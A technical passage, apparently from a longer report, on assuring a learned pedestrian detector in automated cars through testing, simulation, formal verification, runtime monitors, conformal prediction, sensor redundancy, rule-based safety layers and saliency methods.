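Whole encounters can also depend on each other, for instance if testers stage all 600 with one dummy on one street. Sensor errors can be dependent too. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the scenario as a common cause of these errors, since a stationary object may be harder for several sensors to detect than a moving one. An engineer who multiplies the failure rates of a camera and a radar as if they were independent will therefore underestimate how often both fail together.

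### Which encounters matter

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user, and the detector misses every wheelchair user but finds everyone else. In 600 random encounters, there is a 55% chance that no wheelchair user appears and the detector passes. Testing ten times as many encounters would probably reveal the misses, but the detector's overall failure rate would still be one in 1,000, well within the permitted one in 200. The team needs a separate failure limit for wheelchair users and 600 staged encounters with them, because random sampling would take about 600,000 encounters to include that many.

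A dataset's size is easier to check than its coverage of driving situations. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes size tests in which 11,000 annotated images pass and 9,000 fail, but 11,000 images of one sunny street would also pass these tests. The paper also uses error guessing, in which experts use their experience to identify likely failures, such as a network mistaking shadows for obstacles. Dangerous situations are rare in data from ordinary driving, so *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calls for test-track experiments to supply them.

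To estimate the risk on the road from tests of separate groups, engineers have to weight each group's failure rate by how often that group occurs. Zhao and colleagues stress that without these frequencies, the remaining risk is unknown even when the tests cover every scenario on a list. Coverage also depends on arbitrary choices, such as where to divide a continuous quantity like brightness into classes.

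They also give a reason not to seek out rare conditions just because they are rare. A study of large IBM systems found that more than 60% of software faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many such faults may improve safety less than repairing one common fault that ordinary driving would expose. In their models, neither random driving nor selected scenarios is always better. For a pedestrian detector, though, a rare condition should be tested separately if it affects an identifiable group of people, such as wheelchair users.

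### What simulation can replace

Road driving cannot supply enough encounters to show before release that the component stays within its bounds. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate that, for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, showing a reduction in that rate would take about 6.6 billion test kilometres.

Engineers can simulate a child stepping out from behind a van thousands of times without danger, and can repeat the encounter with only the light changed. Ghalan and colleagues needed pairs of images from exactly the same camera position, in clear weather and in fog, which no real drive can provide. Simulation is therefore good for finding failures and comparing two versions of a detector.

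A simulated pass rate is harder to use. If the network handles 30,000 simulated encounters without a miss, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on its failure rate in the simulator. Applying that bound to the road requires knowing how differently the network behaves there, and Zhao and colleagues report a lack of rigorous methods for measuring this difference and converting it into risk.

Ghalan and colleagues tried to replace their simulator's fog with a standard optical formula. The formula reproduced the fog fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the road area of the images, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. This suggests checking a simulator by comparing the network's outputs as well as the images, though the experiment does not show how far either kind of fog is from real fog, since both were artificial.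 For example, a team could stage 100 encounters with a dummy on a test track, rebuild them in the simulator, and compare the distances at which the detector first detects the dummy.

### Proving a limit by hand

Formal verification proves a property for every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has tried. For example, a toy detector takes the brightness of two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates *h* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then a score *y* = 1 − 2*h*. It reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. In a recorded image of a pedestrian, both pixels are at 0.5, and the question is whether the detector could miss the pedestrian if either pixel changed by up to 0.1.

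Both inputs then lie in [0.4, 0.6]. Interval bound propagation carries such ranges through the network one operation at a time:

*x*₁ − *x*₂ lies in [0.4 − 0.6, 0.6 − 0.4] = [−0.2, 0.2]

*h* lies in [0, 0.2]

*y* lies in [1 − 2 × 0.2, 1 − 2 × 0] = [0.6, 1]

The score is at least 0.6, so the detector reports the pedestrian for all of the infinitely many combinations. The same arithmetic works for a neuron with thousands of inputs. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) explains that a weighted sum is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at the bottom of their ranges and inputs with negative weights are at the top.

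The bound is exact in this example, because *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4 give 0.6. Often it is too wide. The expression ReLU(*x*₁) − ReLU(*x*₁) is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives each term the range [0.4, 0.6] and their difference the range [−0.2, 0.2], because it uses only the ends of each range and does not account for both terms being the same number. If a detector's score were 0.6 plus this difference, the score would always be 0.6, but the calculated minimum would be 0.4 and the proof would fail. The calculated range is never narrower than the true range, so a successful proof is valid, but a failed one may only mean that the method was too coarse.

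### How the tools tighten the bounds

One improvement is to carry formulas through the network along with the ranges. A family of methods called CROWN does this with linear formulas. Since *x*₁ is positive throughout its range, ReLU(*x*₁) equals *x*₁, and *x*₁ − *x*₁ cancels to zero. Where the input to a ReLU can be negative or positive, no single linear formula is exact, so CROWN encloses the function between two lines. For an input *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, one possible pair is 0 below and 0.5*z* + 0.1 above. At *z* = 0 the true value is 0 but the upper line gives 0.1, and such gaps add up from layer to layer.

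Branch-and-bound tools remove the gap by splitting the problem at a neuron, according to the sign of its input *z*. ReLU(*z*) is exactly 0 when *z* is negative and exactly *z* when *z* is positive. The tool calculates new bounds for each case, drops the cases in which it has proved the property, and splits the others at another neuron. It stops when no cases are left, when it finds an actual input that violates the property, or when time runs out. Thirty undecided neurons can produce more than a billion cases, so large networks are hard to verify.

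A tool can also split the input range. Cutting [0.4, 0.6] in half reduces the false range of [−0.2, 0.2] to [−0.1, 0.1]. Splitting works well for a few inputs but not for thousands of pixels. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes another approach, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input, but notes that the resulting bounds tend to be looser.

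### What the tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The next report, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranks 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. Its results on six sets of problems show how much difficulty varies:

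| Task | Network | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 138 million parameters | The label survives changes to between one and all pixels | 18 of 18 proved |
| Object detection | Small version of the YOLO detector, 52 × 52 pixel images | At least one box still reports the object | 66 of 72 proved |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The label survives small changes to all pixels | 0 of 45 proved, 36 disproved |
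| Image classification with transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | The label survives changes of 1/255 per pixel | 123 of 200 proved |
| Adaptive cruise control | One network | 50 different specifications | 34 proved, 16 disproved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons, five inputs | Ten rules for turn advice | 139 of 186 proved, 47 disproved |

The result for the network with 138 million parameters shows that size alone no longer rules out a proof. The YOLO result is closer to the running example because it concerns whether a detector still finds an object, but even a 640 × 480 camera image has over 100 times as many pixels as that network's input. Two of the three traffic-sign networks classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly, yet the tool found small changes that altered the label in most of the cases it examined. An assessor can evidently learn little about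 this kind of weakness from test accuracy.

An assessor also has to trust the tool. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. On the transformer problems, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, far more than the winner reported. The people who set these problems had removed most cases with known violations, so an assessor cannot tell from this result whether ACT was better or wrong.

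Rounding can also lead two tools to conflicting verdicts. On the 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck 17 violations, 51 verdicts in total, so the two tools' results conflicted on at least one problem. Neither lost points, because the rules do not penalise a reported violation that depends on a rounding tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output their proofs so that others can check them. Until then, a manufacturer would do well to run two unrelated tools and require a safety margin larger than the rounding error.

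### Steering in fog

Ghalan and colleagues used these methods on small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images at 32 km/h. They trained two networks for a highway and two for an urban arterial road, with between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons. One network for each road learned only from clear weather, and the other also from fog, night and low sun. At points along the route, the team rendered the same view in clear weather and in the other conditions, then considered every blend of the two:

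*x*(*s*) = *x*(clear) + *s* · (*x*(fog) − *x*(clear)), with *s* between 0 and 1.

This reduces thousands of uncertain pixels to one uncertain number, *s*. The team divided the range of *s* into 16 pieces and calculated how far the steering could move from its clear-weather value within each piece. They averaged the result along the route and compared the average with the steering error that would use up the car's 67 centimetres of room in the lane in 1.85 seconds.

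On the highway, all six verdicts for fog, night and low sun matched how the car drove. But the team had chosen the 1.85 seconds from the highway drives, so the arterial road, where they reused the figure, is the better test. Four of the six verdicts matched there. In the other two cases, the proof failed even though the network kept the car in its lane. The calculation allowed the fog or darkness to change from one point to the next in the worst possible way, which didn't happen on any test lap.

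The calculated steering error can be larger in intermediate conditions than in the full conditions that were tested. For the clear-weather network on the arterial road, it was 69% of the limit in full fog but 101% at a 41% blend. For low sun, it was 37% at full strength and 187% at a 60% blend. A check of the full conditions alone would have missed both excesses. The blends do not explain why the car left its lane in both full conditions, where the calculated error was within the limit. It may have done so because a car that has begun to drift views the road from positions the calculation did not cover. The team has not yet driven the car in the intermediate conditions.

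The method can also certify a network that steers poorly. The arterial network trained on all conditions passed for low sun, although the car used all 67 centimetres available to it. The proof limits only how much the steering changes from its clear-weather behaviour, and this network already strayed by 40 centimetres in clear weather.

### Training for robustness

Engineers can also train a network so that small changes to its input affect it less. In adversarial training, they repeatedly search for the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, and train the network on the changed images. In certified training, they calculate bounds like those above during training and penalise the worst score the bounds allow. The network is then easier to verify.

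Ladner and colleagues report current results for certified training on small photographs in ten categories. If every pixel value may change by up to 2/255 of its range, one network classifies 83.5% of the unchanged images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that it classifies 66.0% correctly under every such change. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, only about 3% of the brightness range, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. A pedestrian detector that lost this much accuracy would be useless, so engineers have to show that certified training leaves the detector accurate enough on its own task. The training may also alter the explanations they get from the network.

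Limited computing time lowers some of these figures. A wider network classified 85.4% of unchanged images correctly. The tool proved it robust on 60.3% of the images but ran out of time on another 14.3%, so the true share lies between 60.3% and 74.6%.

Randomized smoothing avoids calculating bounds inside the network. Engineers add random noise to many copies of an image, run the detector on each, and take the majority answer. Two similar images produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so if nearly all copies of one image yield "pedestrian", most copies of the other must as well. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and a probability *p* above one half that a noisy copy yields "pedestrian", the majority answer cannot change within a radius of

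*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the detector reports a pedestrian in all of 1,000 noisy copies. By the 3/*n* rule, *p* is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and *R* is about 0.69. That would permit one pixel value to change by 69% of its range. If the change is spread evenly over a 52 × 52 colour image, every value can change by about 2/255, and over a 640 × 480 image by less than a tenth of that.

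Smoothing works for a network of any size, because engineers only need to run the network. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, so the car would have to take the vote too. With 1,000 copies of each image and ten images a second, the network would have to run 10,000 times a second. Using 100 copies reduces the radius to at most 0.47. The noise may also hide a distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels.

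### The missing definition of a pedestrian

Nobody can fully specify what counts as a pedestrian, so no engineer can prove that the detector finds every one. If engineers had a complete mathematical definition, they could use it as the detector. Faster tools solve only the problem of verifying a learned component, which *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a group that included Airbus, Renault and Continental, lists separately from the difficulty of specifying one.

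Engineers usually start instead from an image that a person has labelled and prove that nearby images get the same answer. These proofs often cover only very small changes. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a microsecond. Simply enlarging the set of pixel changes does not help because, as Ghalan and colleagues note, a set large enough to include the night-time version of an image also includes images that no camera could produce.

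One alternative is to describe the changes by their physical cause, as the steering experiment did for fog. A uniform change in brightness can be much larger than 3% and still be easy to verify, because a single number describes it. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) mentions work on runway landing and lane tracking that uses a model of how the camera forms its image. This approach works better for conditions that engineers can describe, such as light or camera angle, than for the variety of human bodies and clothing.

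A learned image generator can cover more of that variety. In another part of the competition, one network generates pictures of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance for a whole range of distances and surroundings. α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 of 21 cases and disproved it in 12. The generator supplies the missing definition of "a picture of a vehicle 20 metres ahead", which is whatever it produces for 20 metres. If it never produces a vehicle with a bicycle rack, the proof does not cover one, so the engineer also needs evidence that the generator is adequate.

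The objection is much weaker for parts of the car that do not process images. The collision-avoidance networks in the table have five numerical inputs, and engineers can state rules over large ranges of them. They could do the same for a learned function that decides when to brake from speed and measured distance. For example, they could try to prove that it always brakes when a reported pedestrian is closer than the stopping distance. If they succeeded, only the detector would lack a complete proof.

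Proofs can strengthen each test of the detector itself. If testers stage 600 independent encounters and prove for every one that no brightness change of up to 10% makes the detector fail, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the same holds for at least 99.5% of such encounters. Each encounter then covers a range of lighting instead of a single setting, but the conclusion still depends on how the testers chose the 600. A disproof requires only a labelled image and a harmless change that makes the detector fail, not a definition of a pedestrian. The engineer still has to find out why the detector failed and how often the car will meet such a case. For people and conditions that neither the tests nor the proofs cover, the car will need checks that run while it drives.

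## Keeping the component within its bounds on the road

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks a learned component's inputs, internal state or outputs while the car drives. It can flag images unlike the training data, estimate how uncertain the component is, or compare the component's output with another sensor's. Other safeguards limit what the car may do, regardless of the component's output. The car needs a safe response when a check fails, and even braking carries some risk in traffic.

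### Recognising an unfamiliar image

An input can be unfamiliar to a network even when it lies well inside the operational design domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings the engineers chose. Conditions can also shift as a whole, as when a car driving at night uses a detector trained only on daytime images. Hodge and colleagues call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes while the relation between an input and its correct label, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same.

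Most out-of-distribution detectors use the network's features, the numbers it calculates from an image before producing its output. In the nearest-neighbour method, engineers store the features of the training images. The car then measures the distance from each new image's features to one of the closest stored sets, such as the fifth closest, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Another method, ViM, finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures how much of a new image's features lies outside them.

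The threshold determines how often false alarms occur. If 1% of ordinary images exceed it, a camera that takes ten images a second will set off an alarm every ten seconds on average.

A more basic problem is that an image's unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign that the detector has missed a pedestrian. Detectors often miss a child half hidden by a parked car, although the sight is familiar, while a strange advertisement on a bus may be new to the network but harmless. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether three out-of-distribution methods could pick out the everyday photographs in which a detector had missed someone. It measured this by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random image with a miss a higher alarm score than a random image without one. Guessing scores 50%, and the three methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%.

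The team therefore trained a monitor on labelled examples of misses. It compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision network, and raises an alarm when the two diverge. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the photographs, but 84.5% of those in photographs the monitor accepted at a false-alarm setting of 5%. In rain, snow and fog, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for new kinds of images, which contradicts its own results.

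These figures leave out the people in rejected images, but the car still has to respond to them. The monitor also has to run a second large network. Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet studied the resulting delay, which would lengthen the stopping distance.

### Estimating uncertainty

A detector normally attaches a confidence score to each box it draws. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 contain a person. Raw scores are often miscalibrated, but engineers can correct them using labelled images held out from training. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits a non-decreasing curve that maps raw scores to observed frequencies. If only 60% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 contain a person, the curve maps 0.8 to 0.6.

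This correction takes almost no computing time, but it cannot reveal a missed pedestrian, because the detector gives no box or score for one. The scores of other objects in the image can even be misleading. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested low confidence as a warning of missed road users and got an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing. They suggest that scenes with a miss tend to contain more objects, at least one of which gets a high score.

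An ensemble estimates uncertainty differently, by comparing the outputs of several networks. Engineers train the networks from different random starting points, and the car runs all of them on each image. If five networks place a pedestrian at 24, 25, 25, 25 and 26 metres, the car can rely on the distance more than if the estimates are 17, 22, 25, 30 and 36 metres. Wide disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble by running one network several times, with randomly chosen parts switched off each time.

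Five networks need roughly five times the computing power of one. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) regard this as a limit on such methods in real-time detection. They use a method that needs less computing power, training a single network to output its expected error along with each box. The networks in an ensemble can also share an error. If no training image shows a person in reflective strips, all five may classify the road as empty.

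### A limit with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a network's estimates into ranges with a stated error rate. In the split version, engineers set aside labelled examples that they did not use for training. Suppose they have 999 pedestrians that the detector found, with the true distance to each. They calculate the size of the distance error for each pedestrian and sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest. For *n* examples and an error target α, the limit *q* is the error at position

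⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈1,000 × 0.99⌉ = 990,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 990th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the car treats every distance estimate as correct to within 0.8 metres.

The reasoning is simple. If the next pedestrian comes from the same source as the other 999, their error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. It falls among the lowest 990 with a probability of 99%, and is then no larger than the limit. The exact guarantee is

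*P*(|true distance − estimated distance| ≤ *q*) ≥ 1 − α,

provided that the 1,000 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. It holds for any network, although a poor network will produce a limit too wide to be useful.

The probability is an average over all pedestrians and all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With any one set of 999, the true share within the limit typically differs from 99% by about 0.3 percentage points. Ries and colleagues write that the share observed on an evaluation set lies within a range, which here would be 99% to 99.1%. Strictly, that range applies only to the average over many calibration sets.

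The 99% guarantee also does not apply to each group separately. If 5% of the pedestrians in the calibration data are walking in rain, and all the errors above the limit occur among them, the error exceeds the limit for 1% of pedestrians overall but for 20% of those in rain. The guarantee does not cover pedestrians the detector missed, because they have no estimated distance.

For a box in the image, engineers have to set error limits for four edges at once. Ries and colleagues divide the error target by four, so a 1% target for the box would mean taking the 998th smallest error for each edge. They also scale the limits by the network's expected error, so the limits are narrower for easy objects and wider for hard ones. On three driving datasets, this improved a combined score for width and accuracy by up to 39% without reducing coverage, the share of true values within the limits.

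### When the weather or the city changes

The guarantee assumes that the error for a new pedestrian is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of clear-weather errors. Fog breaks this assumption because errors in fog will more often rank near the top. If the errors follow a bell curve and fog doubles them, a limit that covered 99% of pedestrians in clear weather will cover only about 80% in fog. A new city can have the same effect if its streets are more crowded or its cars are parked closer to the crossings.

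*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that one method's coverage was about 80%, 67% and 40% on three increasingly difficult sets of foggy images. Engineers could guard against such drops by calibrating for the worst environment they know. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports that this kept coverage high in every test environment but caused severe over-coverage. A car calibrated this way would have distance limits so wide that it brakes far too early.

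Some shifts in the data do not push coverage below its target. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), limits calibrated on slow traffic with a 90% target covered 99.8% of the movements of fast vehicles. Fast vehicles follow straighter paths, so their movements were easier to predict, and limits calibrated on fast vehicles might well fail on slow ones. The paper also reports about 91% coverage in five unfamiliar scenes with pedestrians, but the limits were calibrated on half the test data from each scene, and a car entering a new city has no labelled data from it.

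### Asking a second sensor

A radar may register something in the road where the camera's network finds nothing. If the detector misses a share *p* of pedestrians, and the monitor catches a share *c* of those misses in time, the residual miss rate is

*p*(1 − *c*).

In the running example, the system may fail in at most one encounter out of 200. A detector that fails in one out of 100 would meet this limit if a monitor caught half of its misses. If the monitor caught 90% of them (*c* = 90%), the system would fail in one encounter out of 1,000.

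If the radar and camera fail independently, an engineer can take *c* from the radar's general performance. A radar that misses 10% of pedestrians would then catch 90% of the camera's misses. But suppose half the camera's misses are people partly hidden behind parked cars, and the radar misses 60% of these people and 10% of the others. It then fails to catch 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% of the camera's misses, so *c* is 65% and the residual rate is one in 286.

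Engineers therefore have to measure *c* on the detector's own misses. These are rare, so the measurement requires a lot of data. By the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure, showing that *c* is above 95% takes about 60 misses, all of them caught. A detector that fails in one encounter out of 100 produces that many in about 6,000 encounters.

The same problem affects voting between sensors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives an example in which a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the paper estimates their miss rates as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002 and, assuming they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together as 1.1 in 100,000. If all three sensors miss the pedestrian for a shared reason in one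 encounter in 10,000, the vote fails about ten times as often.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, divides its perception into a camera-only subsystem and one that uses radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. In describing the method, Mobileye multiplies the probabilities that each subsystem misses an object, which assumes that the misses are independent. Using different sensors makes failures less dependent, but a person behind a parked van can be hidden from both the camera and the lidar.

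Running a second network on the same camera costs less than adding a second sensor, but both networks are affected by the camera's weaknesses. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares the outputs of different perception networks and raises an alarm when they disagree. This approach has only been evaluated qualitatively so far. Other monitors, such as the one in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), compare a driving model's written reasons with its planned path.

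*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) explains that a sufficiently independent monitor can allow engineers to treat the learned component as unrelated to safety. The monitor must then meet the strict development requirements that would have applied to the component. The paper's rough scoring of cost and difficulty gives a monitor 7 points and three or more redundant learned components 11, where lower is better. The advantage shrinks if the monitor is itself a neural network, because engineers then have to establish its reliability too.

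### What each caught miss costs

Yatbaz and colleagues measured the trade-off on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. Their monitor checks a lidar-based detector by summarising its internal values with simple statistics, such as averages and maxima, and examining four successive frames. In 918 of the 6,019 test frames, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The table shows the results at different alarm thresholds. Its last column applies the catch rates to the running example, assuming the monitor catches the same share of encounters as of frames.

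| Misses caught (*c*) | False alarms in frames without a miss | Residual rate if *p* is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 1 in 200 |
| 80% | 50% | 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 64% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 95% | 76% | 1 in 2,000 |

Even at the lowest setting, only about 27% of the alarms were correct, although misses were common in these frames. If one frame in 200 contained a miss, only about 1% would be correct.

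No car could brake hard at every such alarm. Suppose a manufacturer tolerates one unnecessary emergency stop in 100,000 kilometres. At 50 km/h and ten images a second, the car processes 72 million images over that distance, and at most one may trigger a false stop. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, but false alarms in neighbouring images tend to occur together, and waiting for more alarms leaves less distance to stop. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the monitor only as a supplement to other evidence. The monitor's final step takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so unnecessary reactions are a far bigger problem than computing time.

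Monitors for camera detectors have done somewhat better. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, combine features from several layers of the detector and report AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.91 on two driving datasets. For one detector, their monitor flagged 97% of the images with a missed vehicle or person, though judging by its scores, about three in ten of its alarms were false. For another detector, it had the best AUROC of the four monitors compared but failed to flag 21% of the images with a miss, while a simpler monitor failed to flag only 6%. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a car uses only one, an engineer choosing between monitors should compare them at the false-alarm rate the car can tolerate.

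### Simple code that overrides the network

To avoid a collision, a car must detect that something solid is in its way, but it doesn't necessarily have to identify the object. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) base their design in *Perception Simplex* on this distinction. They describe a fatal crash in which the car's software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and, as a result, ignored the person. In their design, a full self-driving system with neural networks does the normal driving, while a separate layer of conventional code looks for obstacles and can apply the brakes.

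The code works on lidar data. A line between the points where two neighbouring laser beams land is almost horizontal on a flat road and steep on an obstacle. The code detects changes in the line's angle above a threshold, which the team set at 10 degrees. Because the rule is geometric, they could calculate the shortest obstacle the code can detect at each distance, which nobody can do for a neural network.

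For each obstacle it finds, the code checks whether the network's detections cover it. If they do not, it checks whether the car and the obstacle could meet before the car is able to stop. If so, it brakes. The car must also drive slowly enough for braking to help. With deceleration *a*, delay *L* and available stopping distance *D*, the highest safe speed is

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

With the running example's braking deceleration of 8 m/s², delay of half a second and available distance of 19 metres, this gives a maximum speed of 13.9 m/s, or 50 km/h. If fog reduces the available distance to 10 metres, the limit falls to 33 km/h.

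The guarantee covers stationary obstacles above a set height, under stated conditions such as a known sensor range, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road. Bansal and colleagues tested the code on 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk in recordings made in clear weather. An automatic comparison flagged 163 possible misses. The team inspected each by hand and found no real misses, attributing 153 to labels larger than the object and ten to the code splitting an object into pieces. An assessor would want someone else to repeat that inspection.

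The design needs a lidar, which the car in the running example lacks. The team's calculation also puts no bound on false alarms, and code that does not classify obstacles will brake for an empty cardboard box. *The Safety Shell* (2023) lists sensitivity to false alarms as a weakness of several such designs, and notes that the safety layer helps only if it does not fail at the same time as the main system.

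A rule-based layer can also check a learned planner. In simulations for *SafetyNet* (2021), such a layer reduced collisions by 95% but increased excessively passive driving by 29.5%.

### A safe distance between two cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that limits the car's actions according to the traffic around it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye. Its best-known rule concerns a car following another in the same lane. In the worst case the rules allow for, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car needs a gap of at least

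*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + ρ*a*)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the least braking it will then apply, and *B* is the hardest braking of the front car.

The authors want regulators to help set these values. For illustration, take ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². For two cars at 50 km/h,

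*d* = 6.94 + 0.25 + 18.47 − 12.06 = 13.6 m.

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must brake once its response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does so will never hit the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules.

The rule's usefulness depends on its assumptions. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 16 metres, and a gap of 13.6 metres can end in a crash. A cautious regulator could assume that the front car can stop instantly, but the required gap would then be 25.7 metres and traffic would suffer.

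The proof also assumes that the car knows the gap and both speeds. If the required gap is 13.6 metres and the true gap is 13, but the perception system reports 14, the car won't brake. Engineers can subtract a margin from the reported gap. With the conformal limit of 0.8 metres from the earlier example, the car would treat the 14 metres as 13.2 and brake. Speed errors matter more here. If the front car is doing 40 km/h and the system reports 50, the car calculates a required gap of 13.6 metres when it needs 18.

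If the network misses the front car, there is no gap to calculate, so the rule never applies. Mobileye's guarantee that a car following RSS will never cause an accident covers only driving decisions, and Mobileye treats perception failures separately. A missed pedestrian is a perception failure, so RSS would not address the main hazard in the running example.

### What the car does when a check fails

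An emergency-braking assistant can switch itself off and warn the driver. This is easy to build, but in fog it removes the assistance when the driver may need it most. A car that drives itself with a human as backup has to keep driving until that person is ready to take over. At 50 km/h, it travels 69 metres if the driver takes five seconds to respond. A driverless car has to slow down and find somewhere to stop without help.

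Stopping immediately is not always safe. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that needless braking is uncomfortable but causes no crash if other drivers keep a safe distance, but they often don't. With the values above, a following driver who takes one second to respond needs a gap of 24 metres, and someone driving one second behind has only 14. This supports the SMIRK team's rating of ghost braking as barely controllable.

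An unreliable alarm is more useful when it triggers a milder response. If a self-driving car slows from 50 to 30 km/h when the images look unfamiliar, its stopping distance falls from 19 to 8.5 metres. A false alarm then causes some delay, and the car can reserve hard braking for when independent evidence points to an obstacle.

BMW documents a similar safeguard for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the car switches to a fallback path only when the planned path violates the constraints of two separate channels, so an error in one channel alone cannot cause the switch. A separate safety requirement covers false braking.

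An outsider cannot calculate *p*(1 − *c*) from the manufacturers' descriptions of their designs. BMW's paper states that its example figures sacrifice realism for clarity, and Mobileye's page gives no measured rate at which both of its subsystems miss the same object. The manufacturers can collect such data, because a monitor can also save the images that triggered it. *Connected Dependability Cage* describes a system that records unfamiliar scenes for this purpose. Engineers then have a set of likely failures, but they still must find out what in each image caused the network to fail.

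## Explaining a trained network to its engineers, and checking the explanation

Suppose a car's monitor has saved an image in which the detector missed a pedestrian wearing reflective strips, and an engineer at the manufacturer has to find out why. The network was not designed to be interpretable, so she needs a post-hoc method, which explains a network after training. Most such methods score how much each part of the image contributed to the output, which is called an attribution, and display the scores as a saliency map. She also has to check the map, because some popular methods produce much the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights.

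### Gradients

The simplest attribution method measures how much the output changes when a single pixel changes slightly. For an output *S* and a pixel *x*ᵢ, this is the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ. A single backward pass through the network computes it for all pixels.

Gradients can mislead because they describe only the effect of tiny changes. The two-pixel detector from the verification example calculates *y* = 1 − 2 · ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and reports a pedestrian if *y* is above 0.5. With *x*₁ = 0.4 and *x*₂ = 0.5, the ReLU outputs zero and *y* is 1. A slight change to either pixel has no effect, so both gradients are zero and the saliency map is blank. But if *x*₁ rises to 0.8, *y* falls to 0.4 and the detector no longer reports a pedestrian.

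Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several refinements. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image *x̄*, which represents the absence of the features, to the real image:

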